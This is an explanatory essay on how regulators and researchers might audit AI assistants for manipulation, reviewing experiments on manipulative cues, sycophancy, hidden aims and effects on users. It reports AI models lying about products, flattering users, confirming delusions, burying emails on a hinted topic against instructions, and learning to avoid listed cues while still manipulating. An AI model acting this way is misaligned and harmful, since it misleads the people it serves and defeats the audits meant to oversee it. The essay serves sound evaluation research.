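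This test shows the practical appeal of auditing a model's conduct. Developers can run it before release and repeat it on every new version, and each run takes about ten minutes for a model accessed over the internet. No real person has to hear arguments for joining a terrorist group. But the test measures persuasion rather than manipulation, since a model that used only sound reasons would still count as making an attempt. An attempt is objectionable because of its topic, so the audit relies on a judgment about which beliefs and actions are harmful, as an outcome test does.

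### Do labellers agree?

If two careful people can't agree on whether a reply contains a cue, a company can reasonably dispute its score. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when most replies are innocent. Suppose two labellers each mark 10% of replies as manipulative. If they chose at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, mostly by both marking replies as innocent. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa:

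*kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If the two labellers agreed on 91% of replies, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

In two studies, people judged only whether a conversation contained manipulation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, had three students label each of 4,000 film dialogues. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) had five students label conversations among several people. The table compares the students' agreement with the agreement in the three audits. The studies use slightly different statistics, but 1 always means perfect agreement.

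| Study | What the labellers looked for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Six tactics in replies to a goodbye | 0.91 to 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Any manipulation | 0.60 |
| Kowal and colleagues | Any attempt to persuade | 0.57 among people, 0.66 between people and the model judge |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Any manipulation | 0.43 |
| Kran and colleagues | "Sneaking" | 0.42 to 0.56 between people and each model judge |

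Checking for narrow cues in a narrow setting seems to work much better than asking a general question about manipulation. The labellers in *SELF-PERCEPT* found anger and shaming fairly easy to judge, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. This makes sense, because whether a denial is manipulative depends partly on whether it is true, which the conversation may not show. Even when Wang and colleagues' labellers agreed that a dialogue was manipulative, sometimes no two named the same technique.

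The choice of model judge also affects the result. When Kowal and colleagues gave five judges the same conversations, the share of replies on harmful topics they classified as attempts ranged from 57% to 74%. A standard that failed models above 65% would pass or fail the same model depending on the judge.

Asking a judge to rate how strong the influence is doesn't help much. Kowal and colleagues' judge was reasonably good at telling attempts from non-attempts, but when rating intensity on a 100-point scale, it did about as well as guessing and chose numbers such as 85 far too often. Spotting a tactic also doesn't show how well it worked. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative strategies didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved across 1,035 conversations.

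### When manipulation is rare

Even an accurate judge can be wrong most of the time when it flags something. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of an assistant's messages are manipulative. The judge catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the innocent messages (its specificity). Out of 10,000 messages:

- 100 are manipulative, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are innocent, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495.
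- The judge flags 585 messages in total, of which 90 are manipulative, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

The next table shows what happens if the judge or the assistant is different. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

| Manipulative messages | Specificity | Flags per 10,000 messages | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 189 | 48% |
| 2% | 95% | 670 | 27% |
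| 30% | 95% | 3,050 | 89% |

An assistant that manipulates people twice as often gets only about 15% more flags (670 instead of 585), so an audit could easily miss the difference. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, but small errors in those rates can distort the result. If the judge's specificity were 94.15% instead of 95%, it would flag 585 messages from an assistant that never manipulated anyone.

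The last row matters because researchers often test their judges on conversations chosen to contain plenty of manipulation. Even if nearly all of a judge's flags are correct in such a test, most of its flags can still be wrong in everyday use, where manipulation is rarer.

Wang and colleagues had a similar result while building their collection. They used GPT-4 to search film dialogues for manipulation, then checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. They judged only 464 of these, about a third, to be manipulative.

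Having people review the flagged messages would protect the company from most false accusations, and reading 585 messages is much less work than reading 10,000. The reviewers wouldn't see the ten manipulative messages that the judge missed, though, and they would still disagree about some of the flagged ones.

### Does one score describe a model?

A regulator might want to give each model a single manipulation score. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether models that manipulate most in one task also do so in others. The study ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, through 13,590 scenarios in six settings.

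Simple programs scored the results, so the audit needed no judge to interpret the text. In the sales task, for example, a buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and a program compared the seller's answers with the product's record. One seller said a car had done 90,000 km when its record listed 150,000.

The researchers ranked the models in five of the settings by how manipulative they were when their instructions permitted manipulation. They then compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The most manipulative model in the debate task was the least manipulative in sales.

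This is good evidence against relying on one test, but weaker evidence that models have no general tendency to manipulate. With only six models, the correlation for any one pair of tasks could be far from the true value by chance. The tasks also measure different things. The debate score measures how often a model shifted the jurors' beliefs, which is closer to efficacy than propensity. Another task measures how little a model contributes to a shared fund, and a model can be selfish without manipulating anyone.

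Auditors should test Marta's assistant in conversations about savings, under the instructions its company actually uses, because instructions can greatly affect how a model behaves. In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining task, models could gain by overstating how much they valued something. None of the six lied when told not to, but when told they could, they lied in 30% to 59% of cases.

### Training against the list

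Kran and colleagues suggest that developers use DarkBench to train dark patterns out of their models. That training could teach a model to treat people better in general, or only to avoid the cues on the list. An assistant that had learned never to invent deadlines might instead tell Marta that lots of people are moving into the locked fund this week. This could hurry her just as much, but an auditor checking for false deadlines would miss it.

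There are signs that this can happen. When Williams and colleagues filtered the chatbot's training data, it switched from lying about bookings to discouraging them. Some of their attempted remedies made models look less harmful on standard safety tests than before the training on user ratings, although the underlying behavior remained.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for 15 manipulation strategies in 13,000 conversations between 13 models and a simulated user. Two blunt forms of gaslighting, flatly denying facts and doubling down when challenged, never appeared. Subtler forms, such as confusing the issue, were fairly common. The researchers think safety training probably penalises the blunt forms, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by comparing models before and after such training.

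In another test, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. It then used less emotional blackmail and did less to make the user dependent on it, but its scores for confusing the issue and other subtle strategies rose. They say the increase may only reflect more cautious wording. If so, the audit penalised the model for being careful.

A regulator could make gaming harder by publishing some cues and keeping others secret. If training reduced the published cues but not the secret ones, the model probably learned to avoid the listed cues rather than manipulation in general. For the standard to be fair, any reasonable developer would have to recognise the secret cues as manipulative.

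Lists also need updating as products change. Kran and colleagues based theirs mainly on the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and they note that an assistant able to send phone notifications might start nagging users. El-Sayed and colleagues write that people's views of acceptable persuasion vary between settings and change over time. But each time a regulator revises the list, it becomes harder to tell whether a new model's results are better because the model improved or because the test changed.

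### Aims that leave no mark in the text

Auditors can't use a list of cues to detect an insurer's motive behind a truthful reminder to stand up. Yet knowing what a system is trying to do can greatly affect how much it influences people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that labels an assistant's manipulative tactics during a conversation and tells the user what hidden aim they may serve. In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. Those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards that aim than those who didn't.

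The labels were unusually well informed because they came from the assistant's own plan. Before each reply, the assistant chose a tactic and a hidden aim, and the interface displayed its choice. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49), and a model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

So accurate warnings can protect people, but producing them for a system whose plans are secret is still an unsolved problem. The experiment also can't show what false warnings would do, since everyone in it talked to a manipulative assistant. In ordinary use, where most advice is presumably honest, frequent false alarms might lead people to ignore the warnings or reject good advice.

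Yue and colleagues had a judge read the models' written reasoning as well as their replies to look for hidden aims. This may catch a model that writes down its plan, but the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained usually wrote that their harmful advice was good for the user.

Comparing a model's behavior across many cases is more promising. In one of Zaman and colleagues' tasks, a model sorted 20 emails for a manager, with instructions hinting that it should bury messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints. Nobody could tell from one archived email that anything was wrong, so a program measured how much more often the model buried important messages on that topic than on others. Claude Opus 4.7 showed almost no difference. Llama 3.3 70B buried important messages on the topic about 20 percentage points more often, even when instructed never to let the topic affect its decisions.

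An auditor could test Marta's assistant the same way, by changing which fund pays a commission and checking whether the recommendations change. But the auditor would first have to suspect that commissions were the problem. Zaman and colleagues knew which emails to count because they had written the instructions themselves.

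## Can auditors measure effects on users?

An auditor who can't tell what an assistant is aiming at could instead look at what happens to the people who use it. There are two main ways to do this.

In an experiment, the auditor randomly assigns savers to the company's assistant or to a baseline, such as a plain comparison of the two funds, and compares the groups afterwards. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the assistant. In an observational audit, the auditor searches real conversations for signs that users came to harm. This shows what people actually do with a product, but not what they would have done without it.

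### How many people does an experiment need?

Suppose 10% of savers make a harmful choice after reading the plain comparison, and the auditor wants to know whether the assistant raises this to 12%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level). They also want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they are looking for (the power). With those settings, the approximate number of people needed is:

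*people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates of harmful choices in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the significance level and the power. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956. Dividing by 0.02² gives 489, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,800 people per group.

| Harmful choices with the baseline | Harmful choices with the assistant | People per group |
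|---|---|---|
| 28% | 60% | About 35 |
| 10% | 12% | About 3,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |

The first row is close to the gap that Sabour and colleagues found between a neutral assistant and one with a hidden aim, so 233 people were enough for their trial. An assistant already on the market is more likely to have an effect like the one in the second row. Even a rise of two percentage points would mean 20,000 extra harmful choices among a million savers.

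Auditors need large groups to measure rare harms because so few cases occur. With 23,500 people per group, they should expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

Following users over time and getting them to answer surveys may be harder than funding the study. Shen and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, and at that rate, paying 47,000 people would cost about $190,000. But a severe harm may take many conversations to develop, and the people who suffer it may be the least likely to answer the final survey. When the harm affects one person in 1,000, a few missing answers can hide it.

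### Users may like what harms them

Asking users whether they were satisfied is a poor substitute for measuring effects, though it is much easier. Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them too readily, show why.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past, such as one about leaving somebody out, with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose whether the model would treat the person's behavior as justified or unjustified. People whose behavior it treated as justified rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the model's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use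 it again.

*Science* published an expanded version in 2026, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that 75% of people apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person after hearing from the critical model, compared with 50% after hearing from the agreeable one. Participants rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. Telling them an answer came from an AI didn't protect them from its influence. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants thought the two kinds of model were equally objective.

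A company that chose between these models by user ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to apologise. That counts as harm only if they owed someone an apology. The written scenarios came from an online forum where other users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but for the real conflicts the researchers had only the participant's account.

The experiments also had no neutral baseline. One model defended people and the other criticised them, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a neutral model by adding a step that removed approving language from its answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, they found that one conversation with a sycophantic model didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's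 perspective less, than one with the neutral model. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but this suggests that criticism may have caused part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Some effects may appear only after many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no conversations. Those who used the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral model. They spent about as much time with other people, but came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family as a source of advice.

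These differences are small, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

An auditor who measures users' feelings only in the first session can also misjudge how those feelings will develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference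 had shrunk to 4 points.

Users showed more attachment to the relationship-seeking versions. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and their sadness increased over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. An audit of only the first conversation would have found that people enjoyed the friendlier versions, but it would have missed most of these later findings.

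An auditor can also take an assistant away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Software blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group's loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more than the one-day group's, and the groups still differed two weeks after the trial. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

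Outside auditors can use this design without the developer's help, and they can study people whose habits have formed over years. But participants know whether they have lost access, which could affect their answers. Only 442 of the 625 completed the follow-up survey.

The results suggest that not every bad effect should be treated as manipulation. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some in the two-week group said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. An assistant may therefore make people lonelier just by being useful. An outcome test that compared using the assistant with having no assistant would count this loneliness as harm, even if the assistant had never tried to keep anyone away from their friends.

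Several weeks may still be too short. Marta's assistant took months to wear down her objection to tobacco companies, and Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

### Searching 1.5 million conversations

Observational audits can look for harms that are too rare for most experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which a person suffers to the extent that:

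- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgments don't reflect their own values;
- their actions don't fit their values.

In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead them to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into thinking, against their own values, that economic needs matter more than the forest. Or it could write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

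This definition works as an outcome test because it depends on the person's resulting beliefs, judgments and actions, regardless of how the assistant influenced them. The researchers chose these three categories because each can lead people to do things they later regret, so the definition also overlaps with an endorsement test.

A conversation rarely shows someone's deeper values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but disempowers the patient only by misusing that power.

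One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer.

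The risk was much higher for some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs usually involved an assistant agreeing too readily rather than making things up. In some conversations, it answered "CONFIRMED" to users who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

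Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments.

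These figures may be too low, because the researchers could see regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who sent a message Claude had written, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude wouldn't appear in the count. Most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so they had no regret to report.

The figures could also be too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would still fall within that margin. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe, these errors alone could account for the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

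Even perfect ratings wouldn't show what the assistant caused. A user who already believed that the police were following him might have become just as certain without Claude. The researchers also found that, among conversations users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models, in who used them, or in what users were willing to discuss.

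In the same set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of "thumbs up" ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs. The share was lower than average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret.

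People who choose to rate conversations may differ from other users, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Still, the pattern agrees with the sycophancy experiments. An auditor who treated users' approval as endorsement would pass many of the conversations that most need checking.

### Predicting effects from the text

Auditors could avoid recruiting large numbers of people if a model could predict how a conversation would affect someone. In their PUPPET study, Shen and colleagues tested whether a model could predict changes in people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,035 people to talk with one of six versions of GPT-4o. Four versions had instructions to pursue a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, with or without using personal information. The other two had no hidden aim.

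Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting changes in either direction.

The researchers then gave four models the conversations and the first ratings, and asked them to predict the second ratings. The correlation between the predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The output of the best existing tool for detecting manipulation or persuasion had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the change.

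But despite the correlation of 0.46, the models' predictions were at best slightly more accurate than assuming that nobody would change their mind. GPT-4o, the best predictor, was wrong by an average of 14.3 points, compared with 15.7 for that assumption. Two of the other models did slightly worse than the assumption. Giving the models details of each person's background and personality didn't consistently help.

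All four models are now old, and newer ones might do better. Even weak predictions could help an auditor compare assistants over thousands of conversations, because many individual errors would cancel out. But errors that consistently go in one direction would remain. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, overestimated how far people would move towards the statement by 2.8 points on average, which could hide a small effect.

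Predicting beliefs is also different from predicting harm. One of the statements was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. A person who came to agree might grow dependent on a chatbot, or might get help they needed. The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show which happened or how long the change lasted.

### Serious harm and vulnerable users

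Researchers can't ethically set out to cause serious harm. Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm and illegal activity, and acknowledge that their data may understate the effects of manipulation when more is at stake. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. An ethics board would presumably reject a trial of whether a chatbot could persuade suicidal people not to seek help. So experiments give regulators better evidence about mild harms than about severe ones, which may matter more.

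The average effect can also be small even when a minority is seriously harmed. Suppose 5% of savers are easily led, and the assistant raises their rate of harmful choices from 10% to 50% without affecting anyone else. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 12%, so the auditor needs about 3,800 people per group to detect the increase. A trial that recruited only the easily led savers would need about 20 per group.

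Vulnerable users are hard to identify. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their main results were no stronger for people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it for more time each day. An auditor who guessed which users were vulnerable could easily recruit the wrong people. If the guess was right, an ethics board would have more reason to object to exposing them to a harmful assistant.

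### Who has the data?

Developers are much better placed than outsiders to run these audits. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily put 23,500 people in each group. It could also compare its current assistant with a more cautious version to see whether the cautious one led to fewer bad results, so it wouldn't have to create a harmful assistant.

Outsiders usually have to rely on volunteers. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to share their own ChatGPT usage records, and 326 of the 442 people in the follow-up did so. Those records covered time spent and messages sent, so they can't show whether the assistant misled anyone.

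Sharma and colleagues had access to a company's data, but to protect privacy they analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person over months. Linking a user's conversations would make slow changes easier to detect, but it would also give auditors a detailed record of that person's private life. Auditors could compromise by following only users who agree to it, though those users might not be typical.

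Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies' conversations could be compared with Claude's. A regulator could require every developer to use the same instructions and report the results, with independent reviewers checking a sample. Even then, a higher rate of harm wouldn't prove that one assistant was worse, because people in crisis might prefer some assistants to others. To tell whether the assistant or its mix of users explained the difference, the regulator would need an experiment that assigned similar users to different assistants.

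## Do the two tests agree when applied to the same conversations?

Experiments that assign thousands of people to different assistants are slow and expensive, whereas a model judge can count manipulative cues quickly. If assistants that used more cues also changed people more, an auditor could count cues before release and skip many of the experiments. Akbulut and colleagues raised this possibility, but when they measured both in the same research, they found no simple relationship between how many cues an assistant used and how much it changed people.

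### Nine studies with 10,101 people

Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more about the topic in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- *Told to manipulate:* They chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
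- *Given only a goal:* They chatted with the same model, which had a covert goal but no instructions to use the cues. Its instructions also forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- *Cards:* They read a fixed set of information cards that favored one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

| Subject | What people judged | Commitment in principle | Commitment with money |
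|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | A proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| **Finance** | How to split money between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Stake part of a bonus on the chosen split |
| **Health** | Which of two supplements to prefer | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

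The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if it crossed the middle of the scale to the side that the model or cards favored. People who already leaned that way, or were neutral, couldn't flip. For them, a belief counted as "strengthened" if it moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

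### How often the model used the cues

The researchers chose eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group ("othering"), making people doubt their surroundings (such as the news or other people), making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

A model judge looked for these cues only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had tested it only on that subject. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by academics who study manipulation and persuasion. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. In a small check of some of these responses, the academics agreed slightly with the judge (0.15, where 0 is chance) and no more than chance with ordinary labellers (−0.046).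 The judge's counts are therefore rough, but good enough to show a large difference.

The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt.

The 8.8% doesn't show how Gemini treats ordinary users, because even this version had a covert goal. The researchers also generated conversations with simulated users, in which Gemini used cues in 1.9% of its responses when told only to help the user decide.

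### How often people changed

The table shows the percentage of eligible participants with each result, calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios. Bold marks the three rows where the two versions of the model differed significantly.

| Result | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
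| Policy: petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donation | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance: belief strengthened** | **49%** | **42%** | **17%** |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: bonus staked | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health: belief strengthened** | **59%** | **50%** | **58%** |
| **Health: belief flipped** | **55%** | **41%** | **46%** |
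| Health: adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Cues were counted only for policy conversations. In those, the model told to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many responses as the other version did, but none of the four policy results differed significantly between the two versions. This is the main evidence that a higher propensity to manipulate does not always come with greater efficacy.

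The cues may still have had an effect. The version told to manipulate did at least slightly better in all 12 rows, which suggests a small advantage, although the rows aren't independent because the same people appear in several of them. For the two policy beliefs, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 or 6 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The two versions also differed in more than their cues, since only one was told not to deceive. Any advantage the other version gained may have come from freedom to make things up. That freedom could matter most in health, where the supplements didn't exist and an honest model had little to say beyond the descriptions in its instructions. Participants rated the health model that had only a goal as less knowledgeable than the one told to manipulate (2.78 against 3.32 out of 5), and it was worse than the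 cards at strengthening beliefs.

### Differences between subjects and countries

King (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and noted that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible participants, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be because the health cards contained what looked like focus-group reviews, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

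Without the comparison to the baseline, health doesn't look especially safe, because the model told to manipulate strengthened beliefs at least as often in health as in the other two subjects. The tasks differed too much to rank the subjects fairly, but an auditor who used only one set of cards as the baseline could judge a model safe only because that baseline was strong.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up, donate or pay. So outcome measures can conflict with each other as well as with a count of cues.

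These comparisons show that a regulator in one country shouldn't rely on a test from another. Because they included people who read the cards, we can't tell from them whether Indians are more or less susceptible to AI in particular.

### Cues and change in the same conversation

Comparing two versions of a model can hide differences between cues, so the researchers also checked whether policy conversations with a given cue were more likely to change people's beliefs or behavior. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in both. Othering and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief.

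These results are weaker than the comparison between versions. The researchers tested at least four cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and 16 tests would produce about one significant result by chance. They also revised the figures after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

Failure to persuade could also cause the model to appeal to fear. If someone firmly opposes facial recognition and rejects every argument for it, the model might turn to fear because nothing else has worked. Appeals to fear would then be correlated with failure even if they had no effect or helped a little. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model, but they did not randomize which conversations contained an appeal to fear.

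### A goal with and without a list of tactics

Sabour and colleagues' trial with 233 people came closer to testing what tactics add. Each participant discussed hypothetical decisions with one of three assistants built on GPT-4o:

- A neutral assistant tried to serve the user.
- A second assistant had a hidden aim. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one.
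- A third assistant had the same aim and points, plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology and social science.

One financial decision was which fitness tracker to choose. The harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one that cost more than the user's budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. One emotional decision was how to respond to criticism at work, and the harmful options included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

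The December 2025 version of the paper reports how much each manipulative assistant raised the odds that people would rate the targeted harmful option above the best one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last two columns convert the odds ratios into percentages, assuming that 20% of people would have preferred the harmful option after talking to the neutral assistant.

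| Decision | Odds ratio: aim only | Odds ratio: aim and tactics | Aim only, if neutral is 20% | Aim and tactics, if neutral is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial** | 5.24 | 7.96 | 57% | 67% |
| **Emotional** | 5.52 | 5.71 | 58% | 59% |

Both assistants had large effects. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the tactics did not add to the harm, while the latest version reports no clear evidence that they were more effective overall. The more cautious conclusion is sensible because the trial had six groups of about 39 people, too few to rule out an advantage as large as the one shown for financial decisions.

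The second assistant's instructions also called for tactics, telling it to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities and then choose a strategy. So the trial shows that a model with a harmful aim may not need a list of tactics, perhaps because it can already produce many without one, but the tactics themselves may still have been useful.

### Do crude tactics backfire?

One explanation for the gap between cues and effects is that people notice obvious manipulation and resist it. The results for fear and guilt fit this explanation, as do participants' ratings of the policy conversations. Participants rated the version told to manipulate as slightly less balanced than the other (3.50 against 3.70 out of 5) but equally helpful.

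*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides a further hint. It describes interviews with 12 people who tried an early version of its manipulative assistant. The assistant was often so blatant that they recognized what it was doing without warning labels, and the researchers made it subtler before the main experiment.

But if the cues had backfired overall, the model told to use them should have done worse than the other version, and it didn't on any of the 12 results. At most, some cues may have put people off while other cues, or the freedom to deceive, offset that effect.

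### Does the list leave out what works?

More than 90% of responses from the policy model given only a goal contained none of the eight cues. This version still flipped 46% of opposing beliefs, compared with 31% for the cards, so something other than the cues must have been persuading people.

Much of the persuasion probably came from argument. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that models persuade mostly through logic and evidence, while people rely more on emotion and social pressure. The large political experiments also found that chatbots persuaded people best when they supplied many facts. None of the eight cues covers selecting facts that favor one side, or making more claims than a person has time to check.

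This explanation fits the policy results better than the first one. It also means that the gap is partly due to the list of eight cues rather than to process tests in general, since a broader process test could flag a one-sided argument that contains none of those cues.

### Or are the labels too noisy?

A judge that often mislabels cues can hide a real relationship. As a rough guide, if errors in the labels have nothing to do with how far people move:

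*measured correlation = true correlation × correlation between the labels and the truth*

Suppose the true correlation between manipulation and belief change is 0.30. If the labels have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, a researcher will measure about 0.18. If they have a correlation of only 0.1, the researcher will measure about 0.03, which could easily be mistaken for no correlation.

This matters for the other direct comparison of cues with effects, in which Shen and colleagues found almost no link between manipulative strategies and how far people's beliefs moved. They used GPT-4o to run existing detection methods on the conversations. The amount of movement had a correlation of −0.02 with the score for whether a conversation contained any unethical strategy, −0.02 with the score based on *MentalManip*, and 0.004 with a score for truthfulness.

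The detectors may have measured something that doesn't affect belief, or they may have measured manipulation badly, and we can't tell which from these results. The researchers also counted movement in either direction, so a person who moved away from the assistant's advice counted the same as one who accepted it.

Noise can't explain Akbulut and colleagues' main comparison so easily. They knew which model was instructed to manipulate, however the judge rated each response, and on policy, the people who talked to that model still changed only slightly more often, if at all.

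### Does the goal do the work?

Another possibility is that an assistant's aim matters more than its tactics. Both chat models in Akbulut et al. had a covert goal, and so did both manipulative assistants in Sabour et al. In each experiment, adding the goal seemed to make more difference than adding instructions about tactics.

If this explanation is right, the process and outcome tests may disagree less than the cue counts suggest. A process test based on hidden influence could classify both of Akbulut and colleagues' chat models as manipulative, because both concealed what they were trying to do. That would fit the outcome results, in which the two models had similar effects.

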